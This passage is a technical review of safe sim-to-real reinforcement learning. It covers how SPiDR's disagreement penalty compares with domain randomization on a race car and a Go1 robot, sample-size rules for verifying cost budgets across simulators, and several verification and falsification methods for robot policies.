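SPiDR's bound applies to any real system, but SPiDR replaces the unknown distance in that bound with a disagreement that depends only on the simulators. A larger ensemble doesn't shrink the remaining mismatch between the real system and the average simulator, which As and colleagues call irreducible. Engineers can only compensate for it with a larger penalty weight.

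Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, make the related objection that SPiDR's guarantee is relative to the assumed uncertainty set and applies to the training procedure rather than to one trained policy in one actual environment.

Recorded data from the real system can sometimes show that it lies outside the range. Danesh and colleagues define "outside" by the real system's parameter value, so their definition doesn't cover a system that no parameter value describes. However, their check uses the variance of reward predictions on real recordings and doesn't require the parameter value. In principle it could flag a car that slides, but only if the recordings include a slide, and data collected at low speed won't include one.

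### The race car and the four-legged robot

As and colleagues tested policies on two real machines, a remote-controlled race car and a commercial four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. For each method, they trained five policies entirely in simulation, each with a different random seed. They ran each policy five times on the car and ten times on the Go1, for totals of 25 and 50 runs per method.

The car had to reach a fixed goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. A motion-capture system measured its position and orientation. Each step within an obstacle's radius added a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, and each step outside the arena added a cost of 1. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so driving into an obstacle at 2 metres a second costs four times as much as at 1 metre a second. As and colleagues wanted hard collisions to cost more than gentle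 ones.

The Go1 had to follow random commands for its forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. Each command lasted 1,000 control steps, followed by 1,000 steps of a slightly altered command in the opposite direction. A step cost 1 if any joint was beyond 75 percent of its upper or lower limit, and 0 otherwise. The threshold is set lower because the legs can collide with each other before any joint reaches its limit, which can cause a fall or serious damage. As and colleagues also chose this cost because the robot measures its joint angles accurately without filtering or estimation.

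On both machines, plain domain randomization with an average constraint met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on the real system. SPiDR met the budget on both machines.

The safer policies didn't perform worse. On the car, they earned more reward than policies trained with plain randomization, which often overshot the goal because they drove faster. On the Go1, reward dropped by a similar amount for both methods between simulation and the real robot. The usual trade-off between safety and reward doesn't apply when the error that raises the cost also makes the robot worse at the task.

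### A second learning algorithm and RAMU

These results came from SAC, a learning algorithm that stores past experience and uses it to train networks to predict future reward and cost. As and colleagues repeated the Go1 experiment with PPO, which learns only from runs of the current policy. Plain randomization again met the budget only in simulation, while SPiDR met it both in simulation and on the robot. The violation was therefore not specific to SAC, but its cause could still lie in the robot, cost or simulator, which were the same in both experiments.

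RAMU, which gives more weight to bad predicted outcomes, followed the commands in six of 50 trials on the Go1 (12 percent, with a standard error of 4.8 points). The robot fell in the other 44. SPiDR completed every trial without falling.

As and colleagues think that RAMU failed mainly because it trains in a single nominal simulator without randomizing the physics. They didn't test RAMU with domain randomization because the combination goes beyond the published method and its official code. They also used RAMU's default settings but refined SPiDR's penalty weight on the real robots.

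The comparison is therefore better evidence about training in one simulator than about risk measures. It doesn't show how a tail-risk constraint over randomized simulators would perform on hardware. The RAMU result also differs in kind from the others because the Go1's cost counts joint angles, not falls, so a robot could in principle fall often and stay within this budget.

### What the trials can't separate

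The trials don't show which of the three cases caused the violations. If the real car's simulator was the simplified model from the simulated race-car task, the missing tyre forces are an obvious possible cause. But the real throttle response may have been outside its range, or the car may have differed in some parameter that training held fixed. The same uncertainty applies to the Go1. To tell the cases apart, engineers would have to measure the real parameters and add them to the simulator one at a time until its cost matched the real cost.

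The trials also don't confirm the theorem behind SPiDR, because its assumptions don't strictly hold for either cost. The theorem requires a finite L, the most that future cost can rise per unit of distance between two states. On the Go1, a joint that moves from just below the 75 percent mark to just above it raises the cost by 1 over an arbitrarily small distance. The car's cost jumps in the same way at the edge of an obstacle, so no finite L exists in either case. The experiments are good evidence that the penalty works as a heuristic on these robots.

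### Why a wider throttle range didn't help

Widening the ranges may not fix a randomized policy that fails on the real car. As and colleagues tested this on the simulated race car, with a test simulator that included tyre forces. They widened the range of the throttle parameter, which controls how fast the car can drive, from its usual (0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.7), (0.2, 0.8) and finally (0.1, 0.9). Policies from plain domain randomization exceeded the budget every time.

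The main reason is that the extra simulators have the same error, as in the three-state example. In the simplified model, a car with a throttle of 0.9 drives faster than one with 0.6, but it still never slides. Training can therefore teach the policy to handle many top speeds without teaching it to slow down before a bend.

Constraining the average cost makes widening the range even less effective, because widening it in both directions adds slow cars as well as fast ones. Suppose the cost of a run is proportional to the square of the throttle value, which training draws uniformly. Widening the range from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.1, 0.9) then raises the highest cost by 125 percent but the average cost by only 20 percent, so the pressure to drive carefully hardly changes.

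A worst-case constraint would account for the full 125 percent. It might have produced a slower policy, which would probably have done better on the test car even though the simulator didn't model tyres. As and colleagues didn't try this. They widened one parameter on one task under an average constraint, and they accept that widening the range could improve safety in other problems.

Advocates of better ranges could also object that throttle was the wrong parameter to widen. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends identifying the important dynamics as accurately as practical before randomizing over the remaining uncertainty. For the race car, that means adding the unmodelled tyre forces to the training simulator and varying the grip. This is probably the best remedy when engineers know which effect is missing, but it doesn't help with effects they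 haven't noticed.

### Why a smaller training budget didn't help

As and colleagues also tested a simpler margin, training with smaller cost budgets of 7.5 and 0. The resulting policies had lower costs on the real car but still exceeded the limit.

The solver may have failed to converge with the budget of 0 because the multiplier λ could never decrease. Each update changes λ in proportion to the cost minus the budget, and with a budget of 0 this difference is never negative because costs are never negative. If the cost is 50 during the first 200 updates and the step size is 0.01, λ reaches 100 and cannot fall afterward. With a budget of 25, a later cost of 5 would reduce λ by 0.2 at each update. A λ of 100 also multiplies every error in the predicted cost by 100, which can keep training from settling.

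CRPO, the solver that switches between cost and reward updates, has a similar problem with a budget of 0. A network estimates its cost, and the estimate is rarely exactly zero, so almost every update would reduce cost rather than improve task performance.

Even with a perfect solver, a training budget can limit only the cost that the simulator records. Suppose the real budget is 10 and the car can take one of three routes.

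| Route | Simulated cost | Real cost | Within a training budget of 0? | Simulated cost plus disagreement penalty | Within 10 after the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, a few centimetres from an obstacle | 0 | 30 | yes | 32 | no |
| Slow, well clear of the obstacle | 0 | 2 | yes | 3 | yes |
| Slow, briefly outside the arena | 8 | 8 | no | 9 | yes |

The simulated car never slides, so the fast route has zero cost in simulation and satisfies even the strictest budget. Because it is also the quickest route, the policy learns to take it. The third route exceeds the same budget, although it is safe enough and the simulator predicts it correctly.

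Lowering the budget by m has the same effect as adding (1 − γ)m to the cost of every step, so it acts as a uniform margin. With γ = 0.99, lowering the budget by 10 adds 0.1 to the cost of every step, whether the car is moving slowly through the empty part of the arena or driving fast past an obstacle.

A disagreement penalty discourages the fast route because simulators with different throttle values predict nearly the same next position for a slow car but clearly different ones for a fast car. This is partly luck, because the parameter varied in training happens to matter most at the speeds where the tyres slip. If disagreement were high in the wrong places, a state-dependent margin would also penalize the wrong states.

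A uniform margin is adequate when the gap between real and simulated cost is about the same for every policy that training might choose. In the three-state example, the simulators understate the cost of both actions by 0.9, so lowering the budget from 5.4 to 4.5 rules out the risky action and keeps the cautious one, just as the ideal penalty does.

### Why never-enter rules can fail abruptly

The discussion above concerns budgets on expected cost. A rule that forbids certain states entirely can be more fragile. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) argues that cumulative constraints degrade gracefully when the real dynamics differ from the training model, but that strict rules may not. A policy that never leaves the safe region in training may leave it after transfer.

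Reduced-order models deliberately leave out part of the dynamics so that training takes less computation. A drone, for instance, moves sideways by tilting. The full model simulates the motors as they turn the drone to a new angle, whereas the reduced model assumes that the drone instantly reaches any angle the policy requests. On the real drone, a separate low-level controller turns it towards the requested angle, and the drone lags behind. Engineers can measure the size of these unmodelled dynamics.

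In their test, the drone's goal is at a horizontal position of 9, and the forbidden region starts just beyond it, so the reward draws the drone up to the boundary. Suppose the lag carries it 2 centimetres too far for three steps in every episode. If each forbidden step costs 1, the expected cost rises from 0 to 3, which is well within a budget of 25, but every episode now breaks the never-enter rule.

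The limit on failure probability fails abruptly because an episode counts as a failure whether it has one unsafe step or a hundred, and because the allowed probability is small. Rabiei and colleagues allowed a failure probability of 2.5 percent in training, so for a policy at that limit, an error that makes another 2.5 percent of episodes fail doubles the failure rate.

They prove a lower limit on the probability that the drone stays safe for the whole episode:

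P(safe) ≥ 1 − δ − L (e₀ + βD) / (1 − α)

δ is the failure probability allowed in training, e₀ is the drone's initial angle error, and D is the total change in the requested angle during the episode. The controller determines α, the fraction of the error left after one step, and β, the error that each change of command adds. L, which differs from the L in the SPiDR bound, measures how strongly an angle error changes the probabilities of the next position.

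Suppose that L(e₀ + βD) is 0.02 and δ is 0.025. A controller that halves the error at each step (α = 0.5) is safe with a probability of at least 93.5 percent. For a slower controller with α = 0.9, this lower bound is 77.5 percent, and at α = 0.98 it falls below zero and guarantees nothing. Rabiei and colleagues suggest training with a stricter δ to make up for the lag, but with α = 0.9, even δ = 0 guarantees only 80 percent.

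The formula implies a gradual loss of safety only if L is moderate, and L depends on how much random noise the system has. L is based on the largest difference in probability that two models assign to any event. If noise scatters the next position by about 1 centimetre and the model is wrong by 1 millimetre, this difference is about 4 percent per step, and it adds up over the steps. Without noise, the two models predict two different points, so the difference is 100 percent and no finite L exists. The equations Rabiei and colleagues give for their simulated drone contain no noise, so their experiment supports the general trend rather than the formula.

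The experiment used one policy, trained on the reduced model, with low-level controllers of varying quality and 100 starting conditions for each controller. The controllers' natural frequency, which determines how fast they react, ranged from 2 to 12 radians per second, and their damping ratio, which determines how well they suppress oscillation, ranged from 0.2 to 1. The drone entered the forbidden region only when the frequency was at most 5 and the damping ratio at most 0.6. It stayed out with every other controller, although none of them follows commands perfectly. Tests of only the better controllers would have shown no failures and given no sign of how close the failures were.

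When the real system falls outside the range, expected cost rises gradually if a small error causes a small cost, as when the Go1's joint angles pass the 75 percent mark a little more often. On the race car, a small error can turn a near miss into a full-speed collision, and one such collision can use up the budget.

### How much rests on two robots

The finding that plain randomization keeps a cost budget in simulation but breaks it on hardware comes from tests on two robots by one group, based mainly at ETH Zurich. The evidence that a disagreement penalty fixes this comes from the same tests. The race-car test by Vignola and colleagues isn't independent, because As and Andreas Krause co-wrote both papers.

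Some hardware results from other groups are similar. The study of a safety filter also found more violations on a real robot than in simulation, but it did not use a cost budget.

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) tested policies on a physical cart-pole and quadrotor, with and without severe disturbances. Their training method gradually enlarges the set of starting states from which the policy is safe in simulation. The final policies worked better on hardware than those from the first stage, and Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large safe region is essential for successful deployment. This supports broad coverage in simulation, but they required zero violations instead of a budget and didn't compare an average constraint with a margin.

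Han and Feng independently tested SPiDR on two tasks, including driving. SPiDR had much lower deployment costs than plain randomization but also lower rewards, and it sometimes avoided violations by stopping the vehicle completely. These results confirm the safety benefit but contradict the impression from the race car trials that it doesn't reduce reward. Han and Feng didn't repeat the race car or Go1 trials.

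Raibo, the four-legged robot of Kim and colleagues, is the clearest evidence that plain randomization does not always fail. Outdoors, it kept every cost that its sensors could measure within its limit. These measurements are quantitative, come from a real robot and cover a cost similar to the Go1's. As and colleagues undersell them by describing this line of work as using constraints mainly to shape the style of a gait, with largely qualitative evaluations and constraint checks in simulation.

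Slack in the cost budget may explain much of the difference. The logarithmic barrier kept Raibo's simulated joint-position cost at 0.015 against a limit of 0.025, so the real cost could have been two thirds higher without a violation. A multiplier usually lets the policy use the whole budget. As and colleagues tried smaller training budgets only on the car, where the simulated task ignores tyre forces. They did not try them on the four-legged Go1, where the simulator may be more accurate, so plain randomization with a moderately smaller budget might have been enough on that robot.

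## How to check that the budget holds over the range

Engineers can test the policy before deployment by running it in simulators with newly drawn parameters, however they enforced the budget during training. Like training, a test can cover only some of the values in the range. The number of simulators engineers need depends on how strong a claim they want to make.

### How many simulators to test

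Suppose engineers draw N parameter values at random from the training distribution μ, and the policy passes at every one. If the policy fails on a share f of μ, a single draw passes with probability 1 − f, and N independent draws all pass with probability (1 − f)^N. For any f above ε, this is less than (1 − ε)^N. The engineers therefore choose N so that

(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ

If the policy stays within the cost budget for all N sampled sets of simulator parameters, then with confidence 1 − δ it exceeds the budget on at most a fraction ε of the parameter distribution.

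| Largest failing fraction ε | Draws for 99% confidence (δ = 0.01) | Draws for 99.9% confidence (δ = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

Cutting ε to a tenth takes ten times as many draws, while cutting δ to a tenth increases the number by only half. The number of parameters makes no difference, so 688 random draws support the same claim for seven parameters as for one, whereas a grid with ten values for each of seven parameters would need ten million simulators. If a single draw fails, the draws no longer support the claim. Engineers who decide beforehand to tolerate one failure need 920 draws.

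### Why this is weaker than a worst-case claim

Unlike the worst-case constraint, the sampling test allows a fraction ε of values to fail, wherever they lie in the range. Suppose a policy exceeds the budget only when friction is in the lowest tenth of its range, the load in the heaviest tenth and the motor delay in the longest tenth. Independent draws produce this combination once in a thousand times, so 688 draws miss it about half the time. Yet a robot that carries heavy loads across a wet floor may work under those conditions every day.

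The claim also depends on the parameter distribution μ, as an average constraint does. The test does not limit how far the policy can exceed the budget. If the policy incurs a cost of 1,000 on the 1 percent of parameters where it fails, those parameters alone add 10 to its average cost.

Tests can support a worst-case claim only with an assumption about how fast the cost changes between the tested values. If the cost changes by at most 20 per 0.1 of friction, then 111 tests spaced 0.01 apart put every friction value in the range within 0.005 of a test, and the cost at any value is at most 1 higher than at the nearest test. But engineers rarely know such a limit, and slipping can begin abruptly. With several parameters, the grid also needs too many tests.

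### Why the samples must be new

The calculation assumes that the policy doesn't depend on the draws. If engineers train a policy at 16 fixed parameter settings until its cost at each one is within the budget, it is certain to pass at those settings, and the pass provides little evidence about any other setting. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) computes a policy that is robust to every member of a finite sample, with the aim that it should also work in environments outside the sample. To test whether it does, engineers freeze the policy and then draw new parameter values.

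Every change to the policy also requires new draws. If a policy fails and is retrained on the failing values, its results on the same 688 draws no longer measure how it does on other values. Even with new draws each time, repeated attempts increase the chance of a lucky pass. A policy that fails on slightly more than 1 percent of μ values passes 688 draws about once in a thousand attempts, so the chance that at least one of 50 such policies passes is up to 5 percent. Dividing δ by the number of attempts corrects for this. For 50 attempts, it raises the number of draws per attempt only from 688 to 1,077.

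### Why a budget needs many episodes per simulator

The checks so far needed only one test per simulator, but a budget needs more, because it limits expected cost and one episode gives only one random cost. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024), too, the test covers only a sample of environments, and each one is known only approximately. The paper combines both uncertainties into a single guarantee for unseen environments.

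Suppose engineers run n episodes in each simulator, and their rule wrongly passes a simulator whose true cost exceeds the budget with probability at most η. If a fraction ε of simulators exceeds the budget, a random draw then fails the test with probability at least ε(1 − η), so the condition becomes

(1 − ε(1 − η))^N ≤ δ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001 and η = 0.05, N rises from 688 to 724, so allowing for some wrong passes adds only 36 simulators. It takes much more computation to make sure that a good policy doesn't fail by bad luck in any of the 724 simulators.

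As before, the budget is 25 and the standard deviation is 40 per episode. To keep wrong passes at 5 percent, the measured average cost has to be at least 1.64 standard errors below 25. For a 90 percent chance that a good policy passes all 724 tests, its true cost has to be another 3.62 standard errors below that threshold. The gap between the true cost and the budget must therefore be about 5.27 standard errors, which determines n. The last column is for 4,096 parallel simulators running 20-second episodes at real-time speed.

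| True cost in every simulator | Episodes per simulator | Episodes in total | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | about 440 | 0.3 million | 26 minutes |
| 20 | about 1,800 | 1.3 million | 1.7 hours |
| 24 | about 44,000 | 32 million | 44 hours |

A policy whose cost is exactly 25 meets a budget of 25, but in practice it can't pass the check. Multipliers tend to push the cost up to the budget, so engineers who want to certify a budget of 25 should train with a lower one, such as 20.

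Rare, high-cost episodes make the test much longer. If a policy spends one episode in 40 lying on the floor for all 1,000 steps, its episode cost has a standard deviation of about 156, and the test needs about 15 times as many episodes.

Running one episode per simulator and checking whether its cost is at most 25 would be much quicker, but it would estimate the share of episodes that exceed 25, not the expected cost. A policy could have an expected cost of 45 on the slippery floor even if most of its episodes there cost less than 25.

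### Verification inside the training loop

Statistical model checking methods verify, with a chosen confidence, that a system meets its requirements. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) uses one that draws random scenarios and collects those in which the policy fails. If it finds none, the failure probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ.

They applied this check, with ε and δ both at 1 percent, to 25 published policies for four simulated walking and hopping robots. The requirement was that the robot never reach a state the task classes as unhealthy, such as a fall, and only six policies passed.

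In August 2026, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo built the same check into training. Each of their scenarios consists of a starting state and a random sequence of disturbances.

1. Calculate a first region of starting states from a simplified linear model of the robot. The region is an ellipsoid in which a simple linear controller provably keeps the model stable and within its limits.
2. Choose a set of representative scenarios from the region.
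3. Train the policy until it violates no constraint in any of them. The method changes the network's weights at random in many directions, runs each version in the worst scenarios, and moves the weights towards the versions that did better.
4. Draw new scenarios and test the policy. If any of them fails, add it to the set and return to step 3.
5. If none fails, enlarge the region along one axis and repeat. If no policy passes in the larger region, restore the last verified policy and stop enlarging that axis.

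The loop ends when it can't enlarge any axis further. The certificate then gives 99 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of scenarios drawn from the final region lead to a constraint violation or a reward below a stated minimum.

The loop tests one policy after another with δ at 1 percent each time, so the chance that a policy that fails too often passes by luck grows with the number of tests. That chance stays small here because Curcio, Mancini and Tronci report that their check requires well over 1,000 scenarios in a row without a failure, more than twice the 459 given by the formula. A policy that fails on 1 percent of scenarios would pass 1,000 in a row with a probability of about 0.00004, so even after a hundred attempts the chance of a false certificate would be below 1 percent.

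### How much larger the regions became

The verified region was 6.14 times as large as the ellipsoid from step 1 for a cart that balances a pole, and 224.04 times as large for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The cart-pole's state has four dimensions and the quadrotor's has twelve, so if these factors refer to volume, which the method tries to maximize, both amount to stretching each axis by about 57 percent on average.

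The two regions also have different kinds of guarantee. A mathematical proof covers every starting state in the ellipsoid, but only for the linear model. The larger region has a statistical guarantee, tested in a more detailed simulator, that allows up to 1 percent of scenarios to fail.

The next table gives the share of simulated scenarios with at least one violation. Both comparison methods use SAC with domain randomization, and one adds a Lagrange multiplier for the constraints.

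| Policy | Cart-pole, first region | Cart-pole, enlarged | Quadrotor, first region | Quadrotor, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified during training | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC with a multiplier | 2.6% | 7.1% | 47.6% | 54.1% |
| SAC without constraints | 13.7% | 20.2% | 8.6% | 18.7% |

The multiplier's failures don't prove that it broke a cost budget, because a single violating step is enough to fail this check.

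The verified policies needed far more computation than the SAC policies. Training the verified policies for the quadrotor took 14 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, or 32 hours for a version with noise added to the sensors and motors. The SAC policies took about 10 hours on one core.

### Tests on the real cart and drone

On a real cart-pole, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo started the cart 0.10, 0.20 and 0.28 metres from its target, with and without a powerful fan blowing at it. The policy trained with noise settled within 86 control steps (1.7 seconds) in all six conditions, while the linear controller took more than 900 steps in five of them. The quadrotor flew between waypoints in an indoor cage. With the fan on, the linear controller failed, but the policy trained with noise completed the course and had the lowest average tracking error.

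These results are good evidence that the policies transfer, but they can't confirm the 1 percent figure. Six flawless runs would show, at the same 99 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is at most 54 percent. Confirming 1 percent on hardware would take 459 flawless runs.

The certificate differs from a check on a randomization range in two ways. First, it covers a region of starting states, such as positions and speeds, and samples noise in the sensors and motors, but it doesn't vary the robot's mass or friction. Engineers could add these by drawing ξ from μ for each scenario, without changing the formula. Second, the constraints must never be violated, so one run is enough to determine whether a scenario passes. A budget on expected cost would again require hundreds or thousands of episodes per simulator.

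### Searching for values that fail

Random sampling wastes most tests on simulators in which the policy is safe. Falsification instead searches for a parameter value at which the policy fails. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024) do this with Bayesian optimization in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*. Bayesian optimization builds a statistical model of an unknown function from the values measured so far and uses that model to choose the next measurement.

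The function here is the safety margin, which for a cart-pole measures how close a run came to breaking limits on the cart's position, its momentum and the pole's angle. A negative margin means failure. The search varied the pole's mass and length, which are typical domain randomization parameters, along with four starting conditions.

Because accurate simulators are slow, one study used up to three versions of each simulator. The fastest cart-pole version had noisy, rounded sensor readings and shorter episodes, and was estimated to need about a twentieth as much computation as the most accurate one. At each step, the search picks the parameter values and simulator expected to give the most information, per unit of computation, about the lowest margin. On the cart-pole, this reduced the computation needed to find one confirmed failure by a third to a half, compared with searching only in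 the most accurate simulator. Over five tasks, including three driving tasks, the reduction ranged from about 3 to 70 percent.

The faster simulators also produce failures that don't occur in the accurate one, so engineers have to check each failure. With the same number of simulations, rather than the same compute, searching only in the accurate simulator found more real failures on four of the five tasks.

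For a budget, the margin would be d − C(π, ξ), and each measurement would again need many episodes. A single value at which the cost clearly exceeds the budget refutes a worst-case claim, and engineers can add that value to training with its own multiplier. A search that finds no such value proves much less, and its 200 or so measurements can't count towards the 688 random draws from μ because they weren't chosen at random. Engineers can use the search to look for small failing corners and the random draws to bound how much of μ can fail.

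### Checking parameter combinations while the robot runs

A test before deployment has to cover every object and floor the robot might meet, but a test during operation only has to cover the current ones. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulating a planned movement with many parameter values just before the robot carries it out. In the paper's example, one robot arm picks up a box of uncertain mass and friction and hands it to another.

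The check simulates the whole movement only once, with the best-guess values, because simulating it for every combination of mass and friction would take too long. It then picks the moments when the box is closest to slipping or a motor is closest to its limit, and recomputes a single time step at each of them for 48 × 48 = 2,304 combinations. Each result is a risk between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the grip slips or a motor is at its limit. The average risk, weighted by how likely each combination is, has to stay below 0.75.

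With wide uncertainty, the scores were 0.733 for slipping and 0.781 for the motors, so the plan failed. The robot could then test the box, for example with a careful push, and repeat the calculation with a narrower range. Johansson and colleagues imitated such a test by narrowing the range themselves, and the scores fell to 0.319 and 0.367.

One estimate is that 100 parallel threads, each simulating ten times faster than real time, could check a million combinations in the time the movement takes. The simulator used in that study ran at only 1.8 times real time without optimization, which would reduce the number to about 180,000.

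The score has the same weakness as an average constraint. If 40 percent of the probability lies on combinations with a risk of 1 and the rest on combinations with a risk of 0.5, the score is 0.7 and the plan passes. Engineers could apply the limit to the highest risk instead, since they have already computed all 2,304 risks. The single time step also starts from the state that the best-guess box would have reached, and a heavier box might have slipped before then. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest simulating the full movement with several different boxes. They tested the method only in simulation, had no safe fallback movement for the robot, and say the method gives no absolute guarantee.

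### A verified policy that crashed

All of these checks run in simulators, so none covers a real system outside the sampled distribution. Testing 6,905 simulators instead of 688 lowers the upper bound on the share that fail, but doesn't make any of them a more accurate model of the real robot.

In an October 2026 follow-up, *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues used the same training and verification loop to produce very small networks for the cart-pole and the quadrotor. They compared networks that control the robot alone with residual policies, in which the network adds a correction to a fixed linear controller calculated from an approximate model.

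In simulation, the residual design for the quadrotor passed verification with all five network sizes at both 50 and 100 decisions a second, while the network alone passed with three sizes at 50 and four at 100. Both policies had a certificate that at most 1 percent of scenarios would fail, but on the real drone the network alone completed the course and the residual policy crashed at both speeds.

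Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes mainly to the linear controller, which performs poorly when the real drone differs from its model. In a detailed simulator from the drone's manufacturer, where the mismatch was small, the residual policy did better than the network alone. They conclude that whether their guarantees hold in the real world depends on how accurate the simulation is.

Both designs had trained and passed verification with zero-mean random noise in the sensors and motors. Random errors of 1 percent in thrust largely cancel over 50 steps, leaving an average error of about 0.14 percent, but a constant error, such as a motor 5 percent weaker than its model, does not cancel.
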